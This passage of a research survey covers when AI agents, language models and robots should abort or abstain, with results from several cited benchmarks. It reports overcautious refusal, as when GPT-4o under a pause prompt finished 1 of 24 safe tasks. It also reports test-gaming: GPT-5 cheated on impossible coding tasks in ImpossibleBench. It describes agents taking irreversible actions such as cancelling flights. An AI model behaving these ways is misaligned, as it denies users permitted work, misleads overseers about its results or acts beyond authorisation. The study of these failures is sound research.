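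A cap is easier to set than a payoff because the designer doesn't have to decide how much a stop is worth. But it limits stopping only in the familiar environment. The stopping rate in the test environment can be higher than in the familiar one by as much as the total variation distance between the expert's paths in the two environments, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. That distance can be 1, in which case the agent may stop in every episode. The cap also treats all stops alike, so a drone that stops at fifty metres counts the same as one that stops on the landing pad.

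### Stopping at the first disagreement

The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts from a fixed set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. In the simplest case, all of them are deterministic. The algorithm keeps the candidates that match every recorded action, and these candidates form the version space. Suppose an expert always turned left at corners with both a blue door and a handrail. "Turn left at blue doors" and "turn left at handrails" then both fit the data. In a new building, they first disagree at a blue door without a handrail, where the recordings don't determine what the expert would do.

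SeqRejectron chooses one policy from the version space to act and a few others as validators. The agent stops at the first state where any validator would act differently. As long as the acting policy and the expert choose the same actions, they follow the same path through any environment, even one with unfamiliar dynamics. The algorithm therefore only has to stop the agent before it first departs from the expert. The validators resemble the value ensembles in Leave No Trace, but they compare actions, so the agent needs no rewards.

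Using the whole version space as validators would always stop the agent in time, because the expert's policy is in it. But in a large version space, some policy may disagree with the agent almost anywhere, so the agent would stop too often even in training. The algorithm needs a small set of validators that still works for an unknown expert.

Goel and colleagues use symmetry to prove that such a set exists. Suppose we draw ten policies independently from the same distribution over the version space, with nine as validators and the tenth standing in for the expert. On any test recording, each policy has a first step at which it disagrees with the acting policy. The validators stop the agent too late only if the stand-in's first disagreement comes strictly before all nine of theirs. The ten draws are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to disagree first, and the probability of stopping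 too late is at most 1 in 10. With $K$ validators, it is at most $1/(K+1)$.

The real expert isn't a random draw, so the proof also uses the minimax theorem for two-player games. For every way of drawing the stand-in, there is a way of drawing nine validators that is too late at most a tenth of the time. The theorem implies that a single way of drawing validators achieves this against every policy in the version space, including the expert's. The algorithm uses the unlabelled test recordings to find it. In practice, the algorithm combines several sets of validators so that the guarantee holds with high probability.

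### How much data the guarantee needs

The number of validators doesn't depend on episode length, because the argument compares whole episodes. A simpler approach would apply an existing one-step method separately at each of $H$ steps and add up the errors. Over 100 steps, each step's error would have to be 100 times smaller to keep the total the same. Since the number of recordings grows with the inverse square of the error, this would take 10,000 times as many recordings, a factor of $H^2$ that SeqRejectron avoids.

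A longer horizon can still loosen the bound on extra cost, because the bound is proportional to the highest possible total cost for an episode. That total is 1 if the only cost is a single crash, but 100 if each of 100 steps can have a cost of 1. The guarantee also requires a lot of data at any horizon. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the paper's bound requires about 2.1 million recordings from each environment to keep the stopping rate below 10% and the extra cost below 10% of the highest possible total.

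An expert that acts partly at random needs a different stopping rule, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without either being clearly wrong. The agent then adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the acting policy's action probabilities $p$ and a validator's $q$,

$$d^2(p,q) = 1 - \sum_a \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}$$

and stops when the total for any validator exceeds a budget $\theta$. If one policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, the distance is about 0.005 per step, and a budget of 0.05 runs out on the tenth step. If the two policies choose different actions with certainty, the distance is 1 and the agent stops at once.

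Random experts also require more labelled recordings. The number the algorithm needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for random policies, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, for deterministic ones. Goel and colleagues prove that, with random experts, any method whose acting policy comes from the candidate set needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ recordings, even for a single step. Whether the right exponent is 3 or 4 remains open.

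The lower bound comes partly from the cap on stopping. In the example used for the proof, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the states that occur in the test environment make up 2% of training. The agent may stop only 1% of the time in training, so it has to act in at least half of those states. In each of them, the expert chooses one of two actions 54% of the time and the other 46%, and finding out which it favours takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. Only about a $2\varepsilon$ fraction of the recordings contain such a state, which adds the third factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

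### Tests with an expert who takes over

In the experiments, the expert took over when the agent stopped, so costs after a stop still counted. The agent learned from 30 labelled demonstrations in the original environment, and the budget $\theta$ limited stops to at most 5% of a set of fresh training episodes. The next table shows how much stopping narrowed the gap between an agent that never stops and the expert, and how often the agent stopped in new episodes of the original environment.

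| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Stops in the original environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the validators carefully made a clear difference only in Pendulum, where, at a 5% stopping rate, carefully chosen validators closed 99.8% of the gap and randomly drawn ones closed 73%. In the other tasks, random validators did about as well. Whether the validators could disagree with the acting policy in unfamiliar states mattered more. In BipedalWalker, near-copies of the acting policy closed 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree on the test recordings closed 51%.

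Disagreement is a poor signal for when to abort if the problem states resemble those seen in training. After a single shove at the start of an episode, the walker soon returned to states like those in training, and stopping closed none of the gap. Disagreement can also rise too late for the expert to help. In Space Invaders, with an expert that always chose its preferred action, handing off late did worse than not handing off at all.

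### Unbounded losses in a single step

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider a simpler problem in which the reward for acting is unknown. It is a contextual bandit, a series of decisions in which one choice doesn't affect the next input. For each input $x$, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent has no mentor to ask, and when it abstains, it doesn't learn what reward it would have earned by committing.

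The agent knows from the start that committing has a positive expected reward at the origin, which represents the most familiar input, and that the expected reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. These facts limit how bad committing can be at a given distance from the origin, but trying it even once can still have infinite expected regret. This happens to an agent that always commits on the first round if the expected reward is $1 - L\lVert x \rVert$ and the average distance of the inputs is infinite, as it is for some heavy-tailed distributions. Many standard bandit algorithms do commit this way, because they begin by trying every action.

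If every input is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per round goes to zero. Suppose all the inputs in $T$ rounds are at distance $T$ from the origin. Committing could earn 1 each time, or lose about $LT$ at the first attempt, and the agent has no safe way to find out which. An agent that never commits may miss a total reward of $T$, and one that commits even once may lose an amount proportional to $T$.

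Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that always abstains at distances greater than about $\ln T$. It divides the region inside that radius into small cubes and records the average reward for committing in each. It commits in a cube until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative, then abstains there permanently. Using an optimistic estimate keeps the algorithm from abstaining too early and getting stuck doing so.

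With inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero. The part of total regret due to learning inside the region grows as $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of values describing each input. This is $T^{2/3}$ for one value and $T^{11/12}$ for ten, so the method suits only inputs described by few values. The rest of the regret comes from rewards the agent misses by abstaining outside the region. Over 500,000 rounds, the region's radius is about 13. Almost no inputs from a standard normal distribution fall outside it, but about 4.8% of those from a standard Cauchy distribution do, or around 24,000 rounds. In simulations with both kinds of input, Liaw and Plaut found that heavy tails made a standard optimistic algorithm fail, while the cautious one kept regret under control.

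### What each method assumes

The methods replace the missing continuation value with different information, and each has its own limit on how often the agent aborts.

| | Mission abort | SeqRejectron | Cautious bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The machine's condition | The dynamics in deployment | The reward for acting |
| Required information | Failure rates, signal probabilities and costs | Expert recordings from both environments and a policy set containing the expert's | A safe starting point, $L$ and the noise level |
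| Reason not to abort | The cost of an unfinished mission | A cap on stops in training | The reward it would miss |
| Payoff for aborting | Depends on belief and rescue time | Zero | Zero |

Only the mission-abort model assigns the fallback a separate value in each situation, and this requires the most detailed knowledge. In the earlier example, if a worn sensor made a healthy drone show red half the time, two red lights should raise the estimated probability of a defect to 34%. An operator using the old probabilities would calculate 64% and might abandon a sound mission.

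SeqRejectron doesn't require such probabilities, but it can't be used before an expert has worked in the new environment. A version for experts outside the policy set has an error term that grows with the square root of the mismatch between the expert and the closest policy in the set. If the two differ in 1% of episodes, that term is on the order of 10%.

The bandit algorithm can start without an expert or any data from unfamiliar inputs, but it assumes that rewards change gradually with the input. At the top of a staircase, moving a robot's wheel by a centimetre can make the robot fall, and an $L$ large enough to allow for that would make the guarantee almost useless. The bandit model also has no states that trap the agent. Any single loss inside the trusted region becomes negligible over enough rounds, but a robot that falls down the stairs may have no more rounds to make up for the loss.

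## Language models that can stop midway

A program that runs a language model can read everything the model has written so far, but it can't tell whether the final answer will be right. Finishing a wrong answer wastes computing time and may mislead the user, so Davidov and colleagues add an abort action that can end the text at any point. Language models also work as agents, using software tools to send money or book flights, and an agent that aborts late may already have done damage. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tests the simpler remedy of telling such agents that they may quit.

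### An abstention token with a price

Davidov and colleagues use a decision process in which each action appends one token to the text, and they add an abstention token, ⊥, to the vocabulary. A finished answer earns a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and earlier tokens earn nothing. Choosing ⊥ ends the text and earns a fixed reward $r_\bot$ between 0 and 1, so the abort payoff $G(s)$ is the same in every state. If the fallback is a stronger model that solves 60% of the questions passed to it, and its running costs don't matter, $r_\bot$ should be 0.6.

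Training often includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model. The reference model never produces ⊥, so the penalty for choosing it would be undefined. Davidov and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only to ordinary tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. If ⊥ has a probability of 0.2 and an ordinary token has 0.4, the ordinary token's rescaled probability is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$.

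Without the penalty, the objective splits into two familiar quantities:

$$J = \alpha\, r_\bot + (1-\alpha)\,S$$

Here $\alpha$ is the abstention rate and $S$ is the selective accuracy. With $r_\bot = 0.6$, a model that abstains on 40% of questions and gets 90% of the others right scores $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.78$. Raising $r_\bot$ increases the reward for abstaining, so a designer can adjust the balance between coverage and accuracy by changing one number.

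Dynamic value-thresholding stops text generation as soon as $V$ falls below $r_\bot$, where $V$ is the probability that the base model would end with a right answer if it continued without ever aborting.

### What the rule is guaranteed to beat

With the exact $V$, the rule does at least as well as either never abstaining or always abstaining. The proof works backwards from the last token. Where the rule stops the text, it replaces a value below $r_\bot$ with $r_\bot$, and continuing elsewhere doesn't lower the value.

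Dynamic value-thresholding also does at least as well as deciding whether to abstain based on the question alone. Suppose the first word commits a model to one of two methods, each with probability 0.5. One method always gives the right answer and the other never does. With $r_\bot = 0.4$, a program that uses only the question estimates a 0.5 chance of success and lets the model answer, for an expected reward of 0.5. Dynamic value-thresholding also lets the model begin, but stops it if it picks the bad method, so the expected reward is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$.

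The guarantee is weaker against a program that makes its one decision later in the text. With $r_\bot = 0.6$ in the same example, the dynamic rule stops at once, because 0.5 is below 0.6, and earns 0.6. A program that waits for the first word and then decides earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. Davidov and colleagues prove that the dynamic rule can fall short of a decision at position $k$ by at most the expected recovery surplus,

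$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\tau < k\}\,(V_{k-1} - r_\bot)^+\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the position at which the dynamic rule stops, $V_{k-1}$ is the chance of success just before token $k$, and the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. The surplus comes from attempts that the dynamic rule abandoned but that would have recovered by position $k$. In the example, half the attempts recover to a value of 1, so the surplus is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, which is exactly the gap between 0.8 and 0.6. If attempts that fall below $r_\bot$ never recover, the surplus is zero.

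### When the rule is optimal

The theorem that the rule is optimal requires $\beta = 0$ and an optimal base model, so the values 0.6 and 0.8 don't contradict it. An optimal model in this example would always pick the good method and earn 1.

The theorem is narrow because it doesn't cover models that make mistakes, which are the ones people want to stop midway. With right-or-wrong scoring, an optimal model answers every question that has a right answer within the length limit. It would abstain only where no permitted answer could count as right.

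The theorem also assumes that appending a token has no random outcome. The tray robot does worse under the rule even if its ordinary actions are the best possible, because it can't control whether the passage is clear. The same is true of an agent that uses tools, because the result of a search or a payment comes from outside the model.

An appendix to the paper gives a broader argument that, for any base model, the rule satisfies a condition every optimal policy must meet. The condition is the optimal abort rule, which compares $r_\bot$ with the continuation value. In the two-method example that value is 0.8, so the condition requires the model to continue, but the rule stops it. The argument fails here because it treats the text as already ended and so sets the value after the next token to 0. The condition instead depends on the value of continuing with an ordinary token. The argument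 does hold if attempts below the threshold can't recover, because waiting then gains nothing.

The objective $J$ also has no penalty for generating tokens. For a fixed model with $\beta = 0$, seeing one more token before deciding can't lower the expected reward unless that token ends the answer. On average, the new token leaves the estimated chance of success unchanged, and the option to abort limits the loss when the estimate falls. The reason to stop early is therefore to save computing time. Suppose each token reduced the reward by 0.001 and it took 250 tokens to see which method the model had picked. Counting only those tokens, waiting would be worth $0.8 - 0.25 = 0.55$, so it would be better to stop at once for 0.6. If it took 50 tokens, waiting would be worth 0.75, so it would be better to wait.

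### A probe that predicts the final answer

To estimate $V$, Davidov and colleagues train a probe, a two-layer network with roughly 10,000 parameters. The probe reads the language model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model predicts its next token. For training data, the researchers let the model write complete answers, check each one, and label every position in it 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer of 300 tokens therefore gives 300 examples labelled 0, including positions where the reasoning was still sound. The probe can still learn $V$ from these labels, because $V$ is the share of similar partial answers that end up right, and the training loss is lowest when the probe outputs that share.

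In these experiments, the program stops the language model when the probe's output drops below a threshold, so in practice the decision comes from a learned critic rather than from the model choosing ⊥.

The tests used two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). The baselines decided whether to abstain either from the question alone or after a fixed number of tokens, 20 on GSM8K and 100 on OlympiadBench. The table gives selective accuracy.

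| Task and model | Abstention rate | No abstention | Best fixed-position rule | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3 | 70% | 87% | 87% | 98% |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 70% | 88% | 89% | 99% |
| OlympiadBench, Phi-3 | 90% | 16% | 33% | 64% |
| OlympiadBench, Qwen | 90% | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Deciding from the question alone gave at most 34% for Phi-3 and 69% for Qwen on OlympiadBench at the same abstention rate.

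Phi-3 gets 16 of 100 competition problems right if it answers them all. At 90% abstention, it answers ten and gets about six right, so it loses ten right answers but avoids about 80 wrong ones. This raises $J$ if an abstention is worth more than about 0.11. None of the baselines read the finished answer before deciding whether to abstain, so the tests don't show how much accuracy the model loses by stopping early.

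The dynamic rule saves fewer tokens than a probe that decides from the question alone, because the model must generate part of the answer before the rule stops it. The rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as the probe at 10% abstention, and 92% to 95% as many at 90% abstention. On average, it stopped the model in the first half of the answer.

In most of these experiments, Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to reach a target abstention rate, and the actual rate on new problems was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Only the probe's ranking of attempts matters for this, so a probe that exaggerates every probability in the same way works just as well. A designer who sets $r_\bot$ to the fallback's actual worth, however, needs accurate probabilities, and the probe's were somewhat off in every setting. Its ranking carried over well enough that a probe trained on one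 set of problems and tested on the other still beat all the baselines.

The paper also simplifies by fixing the reward for abstaining, and it leaves rewards that vary to future work. For instance, half a correct solution might help the expert who takes over, in which case abstaining late in the text would be worth more than abstaining at the start.

### Telling an agent that it may quit

Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and patient records. The requests are mostly well-meant but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

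Each model ran with three prompts, and the baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. The simple prompt told the agent that it could quit at any time. The detailed prompt told the agent that it *must* quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely, but not if it could first gather that information safely. In the paper's Bitcoin example, the baseline agent picked the first address. The agent with the simple prompt noticed the ambiguity but did the same, while the agent with the detailed prompt stopped and asked.

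The same language model, used a second time, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the simple prompt raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.007, while the detailed prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows the effect of the detailed prompt on six of the models.

| Model | Quit rate | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
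| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

An agent quits by giving a final answer that explains why it is stopping. The baseline agents could also give a final answer at any time, so only the instructions changed. GPT-5 quit 17 tasks, and its average safety score rose by 0.33. The quits alone could have raised the average by at most 0.35, and only if each one had turned the worst possible score into the best. The prompt probably also made GPT-5 more careful on tasks it carried through. The study didn't test a prompt with the safety advice but without the option to quit, so its results can't separate the two effects.

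### How helpfulness held steady

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 104 of 144 tasks and lost almost no helpfulness. If those quits had all scored 0, the other 40 tasks would have had to average 3.7 on a scale that stops at 3. The evaluator must therefore have given credit for quitting. It did so because it was instructed to reward an agent that lacked information if the agent explained what it needed and asked the user a specific question, as an agent does when it quits well.

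Helpfulness also had little room to fall, because most models started near or below a score of 1, which means only "some small chance" that the agent achieved what the user wanted.

The helpfulness score also partly measured safety. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, returned to the same 144 tasks and found that the original instructions for scoring helpfulness were essentially to judge whether the agent had completed the task safely. An agent that sent Bitcoin to the wrong address would have lost points on both scales, so quitting could protect both scores. Plaut, who also worked on the quitting study, removed the safety wording and trained four small open-weight models on recorded attempts, favouring the safer attempt, the more helpful one, or both. Across these training set-ups, more safety went with less helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$).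 This result concerns training rather than prompting, but it suggests that the near-zero loss of helpfulness in the quitting study depended partly on how helpfulness was scored.

The average helpfulness change of −0.03 also combines models that quit often with models that hardly quit. Five of the 12 models quit more than a quarter of the tasks, and on average they gained 0.73 in safety and lost 0.15 in helpfulness. The other seven gained an average of 0.16 in safety and 0.05 in helpfulness. A helpfulness loss of 0.15 may still be acceptable for a safety gain of 0.73, but it is five times the average loss across all 12 models.

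### Tests that include tasks worth finishing

ToolEmu's tasks are designed to be risky, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Detecting excessive quitting also requires tasks that the agent should finish. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones in which the user supplied the missing detail or permission. They compared two methods, a prompt that tells the agent when to pause and a checkpoint program outside the model that inspects each tool call before it runs. The checkpoint looks for missing fields, tries to confirm the current state, and uses a separate model to judge whether the user has authorised the action.

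| Model | Hazards blocked: no policy / prompt / checkpoint | Safe tasks done: no policy / prompt / checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 78% / 90% | 71% / 79% / 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |

With the prompt, GPT-4o completed one of 24 safe tasks, down from 19. It kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-4o was among the models that gained most from the quit prompt on ToolEmu, which would hardly have shown this kind of failure. But the prompt made GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini better at both, so a designer has to test each model. The checkpoint did best throughout, although the hazards closely matched its three checks, which gave it an advantage.

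*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and abstain in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always abstains scores 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have done and abstained correctly on 59% of the others. A model's ability to do a task hardly predicted whether it would abstain on the other task in the pair.

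Simply telling models that they may stop sometimes works. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that letting models flag a faulty coding task for a person cut GPT-5's rate of cheating on impossible tasks from 54% to 9%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

### A threshold or an instruction

An instruction to quit works with any model that accepts text, and the designer can add it in minutes. But it gives the designer little control over how often the agent quits. The same detailed prompt produced quit rates from 0% to 72%. The instruction also doesn't specify how valuable the task is or how much harm an interruption would do, so the agent must decide for itself how much risk to accept. With a trained probe, the designer can adjust one threshold until the abstention rate is right. That requires access to the model's hidden states and answers that can be marked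 right or wrong, which are much easier to get for maths than for managing a person's bank account.

Both approaches also have trouble with irreversible actions. Liu and colleagues found that models were no more likely to abstain when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. In 74% of the failures on tasks where a tool could reveal the problem, the agent had received the result that revealed it and went ahead anyway. In one task, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

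Asking for help is worth much less after the irreversible step than before it, as with the database agent that has no backup. A fixed abort reward like $r_\bot$ would be the same in both cases, so it would give the agent no reason to ask before it cancels.

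## Measuring whether a robot aborts well

An abort rule determines when an attempt ends as well as whether it ends, so testers have to score complete episodes. Suppose a robot without an abort action succeeds in 70 of 100 episodes and fails in 30. With an abort action, it aborts 20 episodes that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded, leaving 65 successes and 10 failures. Coverage, the share of episodes it doesn't abort, is 75%. The selective failure rate, which counts only those episodes, falls from 30% to $10/75$, or 13.3%.

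How much the robot gains depends on the cost of aborting. The table assumes that a success is worth +10 and a failure −20.

| | Coverage | Selective failure rate | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abort action | 100% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Early aborts, costing 1 each | 75% | 13.3% | 4.25 |
| Late aborts, costing 6 each | 75% | 13.3% | 3.0 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective failure rate against coverage as the designer varies the abort threshold. The last two rows are the same point on that curve, although in one the robot stops before it picks anything up and in the other someone has to take a half-carried load from it. At an average cost of 14 per abort, the abort action would bring no benefit. Testers therefore also need to report when the aborts happened, what they cost and what the fallback achieved.

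Error rates for single steps can also be misleading. If a rule wrongly aborts on 1% of steps and the errors are independent, it ends $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of the 100-step episodes that should have continued.

### What would have happened without the abort

In a real test, the tester sees 25 aborts but not that 20 would have ended in failure and 5 in success, because the abort ends the episode early. The tester can estimate these two numbers by also running the robot on similar tasks with the abort action switched off. If failures fall from 30 without the abort action to 10 with it, and successes from 70 to 65, the aborts prevented 20 failures and 5 successes, provided the robot otherwise behaves the same way. With 100 episodes in each group, however, the difference in successes has a standard error of almost 7, so the drop of 5 could be due to chance. The tester also still can't tell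 which aborts were mistakes.

In a simulator, the program can record the abort signal and let the robot carry on. The tester can then score every threshold from one set of complete recordings by looking up when each would have triggered an abort. A single continuation per state may not be enough, though. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, found that changing the random seed barely affected simulated robots' average results but often changed the outcome from a single starting state. Repeating the continuation from a saved state lets the tester estimate the probability of failure.

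Even with an estimate of what would have happened, a detector can get a high share of its aborts right simply because the robot usually fails. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) tested a detector for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. In simulation, 641 of its 682 abstentions (94%) were on episodes that would otherwise have failed. But 431 of the abstentions came from tests with moved objects or altered tasks, where the unmodified models failed 97% of the time. The detector was right in 96% of those cases, so abstaining at random would have done as well. In the remaining tests, 90% of abstentions were correct even though the models failed only about 35% of the time, which is much better evidence that the detector works.

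A tester can also replay a saved state with a different controller. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) restarted a simulated robot policy from snapshots of its failed attempts, taken around the moment of the grasp. The policy couldn't sense the position of its own arm, and it recovered 5.6% of the time. A version with full sensing recovered more than 90% of the time from the same snapshots. Replaying a state with both the task policy and the fallback gives estimates of how continuing and aborting would each turn out. Snapshots for testing an abort rule should come from the moments when the rule fires, because snapshots taken only from failed attempts make continuing look worse than it is.

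The tester must also decide whether the robot may abort later in the continuation. If the tester forces every continuation to run to the end, some premature aborts will look justified, such as turning the tray robot back at the doorway, because the test ignores the option of aborting later.

A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state, but it can ignore a random sample of its aborts and carry on. In 1,000 episodes like those in the example, it would decide to abort 250 times, and a 10% override rate would make it continue in about 25 of them. If 20 of those 25 then failed, the tester would estimate that 80% of aborts prevent a failure, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The average return after an override would be $0.8 \times (-20) + 0.2 \times 10 = -14$, compared with −1 for an abort, so the 25 overrides would lower the total return by 325.

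Overriding a robot's aborts to test them may be acceptable when the risk is a dropped block, but not when it is an injury. The designer can rule out overrides in dangerous states, but then the test gives no information about aborts there. The overrides also have to be random, because an operator would tend to override the aborts that looked least necessary.

### Joint limits on error and coverage

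*Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) uses a design for medical diagnosis that robot tests could copy. A language-model agent reads a patient's history, proposes a diagnosis and suggests the next test. At each stage, a separate stopping rule accepts the diagnosis, orders the test or defers the case for review. Deferring corresponds to aborting with a handoff, and accepting the diagnosis to finishing the task.

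The data came from 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, and the agent could choose from 12 groups of tests. Wu and Rus made the agent complete the full series of tests for every patient and recorded its diagnosis at each stage. They could then compare stopping rules on identical paths, so the results differed only because of when each rule stopped or deferred.

They set two limits: at most 25% of accepted diagnoses may be wrong, and the agent must diagnose at least 70% of patients itself. The coverage limit prevents a rule from passing by deferring almost everyone. If the agent diagnoses $M$ of $n$ patients and makes $E$ errors, the two $p$-values are

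$$p_{\text{error}} = P\big(\text{Bin}(M,\, 0.25) \le E\big), \qquad p_{\text{coverage}} = P\big(\text{Bin}(n,\, 0.70) \ge M\big)$$

where $\text{Bin}(m, q)$ is the number of successes in $m$ independent trials with probability $q$. The rule passes if the larger $p$-value is at most 0.05. For the guarantee to hold, the designer must fix the rule before seeing the outcomes of the test cases, and must apply a stricter standard when testing several rules.

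The example robot has $n = 100$, $M = 75$ and $E = 10$. With the same limits, its $p$-value is 0.01 for error but 0.16 for coverage. It doesn't pass, because a robot with a true coverage of 70% could easily complete 75 of 100 episodes. With the same proportions over 400 episodes, the coverage $p$-value would be about 0.02, and the robot would pass.

In the medical study, the main stopping rule had a selective error rate of 16.9% at 78.8% coverage and ordered an average of 0.68 tests per patient. When the agent decided for itself when to stop, it had an error rate of 30.8% at full coverage and ordered an average of 1.53 tests. More information didn't always help. The agent was wrong 28.3% of the time with the patient's history alone and 34.3% of the time after the full series.

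These results are exploratory, because Wu and Rus had already seen the outcomes of the test cases while developing the method. The main rule was also sensitive to the data used to design it. When they divided the development data in 20 different ways, the rule met both limits in only 6.

A robot test would need two changes. The medical agent can read one more recorded result without affecting the patient, but a robot that continues may break something, so the forced continuations should be run in a simulator. Wu and Rus also use the cost of an abort to choose between rules, but the test's limits don't include it, so the example robot would get the same $p$-values whether its aborts cost 1 or 6. A robot test could add a limit on the average cost.

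### Benchmarks for refusing questions and instructions

Recent benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents mostly test whether a model refuses a question or an instruction, not whether a robot aborts once it is moving. Even so, they show that models strongly tend to act when they should abstain.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced AbstainEQA, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions about a building from recorded video or by exploring it. It pairs 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that call for abstention, such as a question about "the white cabinet" in a room with several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8% of the questions that called for it, while people abstained on 91.2%.

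AbstainEQA also measures excessive abstention, because half its questions are answerable. A detailed prompt raised one exploring agent's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 27% to 99%, but only half of all its abstentions were then correct, so it was abstaining on almost everything. A model fine-tuned on examples mostly learned which words tend to appear in unanswerable questions. It abstained on 83% of unanswerable questions, and 89% of its abstentions were correct, but these results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the images with random ones, and simple classifiers that read only the question did about as well.

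*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested six models that plan a robot's actions from a photograph and an instruction. Its benchmark, RoboAbstention, has 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, for example because they are ambiguous, impossible or based on a false assumption. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of them, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, abstained on 16.5%. On average, the models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that named a missing object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects, where they usually picked one and planned the action.

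On a subset of 1,000 instructions, a prompt with an abstention policy and examples raised the robotics model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. But every instruction in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so the benchmark, like ToolEmu, can't detect excessive refusal.

Unlike a planner, a VLA model that outputs only motor commands can't refuse an instruction in words, so testers have to judge from its movements whether it has stopped pursuing the task. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, ran eight such models on simulated tasks with a false premise, such as a missing object or a physically impossible action. They compared each run with one that had the same starting state but a valid instruction. Despite the false premise, the models completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of runs.

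Models that failed to complete an invalid task had often still tried to do it. Hou and colleagues looked at cases in which a model completed the valid task but not the invalid one. In the invalid task, the robot's hand still made an average of 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the target, depending on the model, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. Counting every incomplete task as a refusal would credit these models with abstaining when they had tried and missed the object.

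A prompt to check the premise didn't reliably help either. With it, OpenVLA's completion rate fell by 5.4 percentage points on invalid tasks but by 20.2 points on valid ones. The robot moves in these runs, but the reason to stop was present from the start, so they don't test whether a robot gives up a reasonable task after something goes wrong.

### Adding a stop to a policy that outputs only motor commands

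VLA models learn by copying demonstrations, which start with an instruction and end when the task is complete. Some training pipelines also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data therefore contain no examples of waiting or giving up. Jang and colleagues gave six trained VLA models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, 200 times each, and the robot started moving every time. Five of the models completed a task nobody had requested, in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes depending on the model.

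Putting "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction never kept a robot still. With three of the models, it made the robot perform more unrequested tasks. Such a model needs a stop rule outside the policy, an extra output, or a separate critic to stop.

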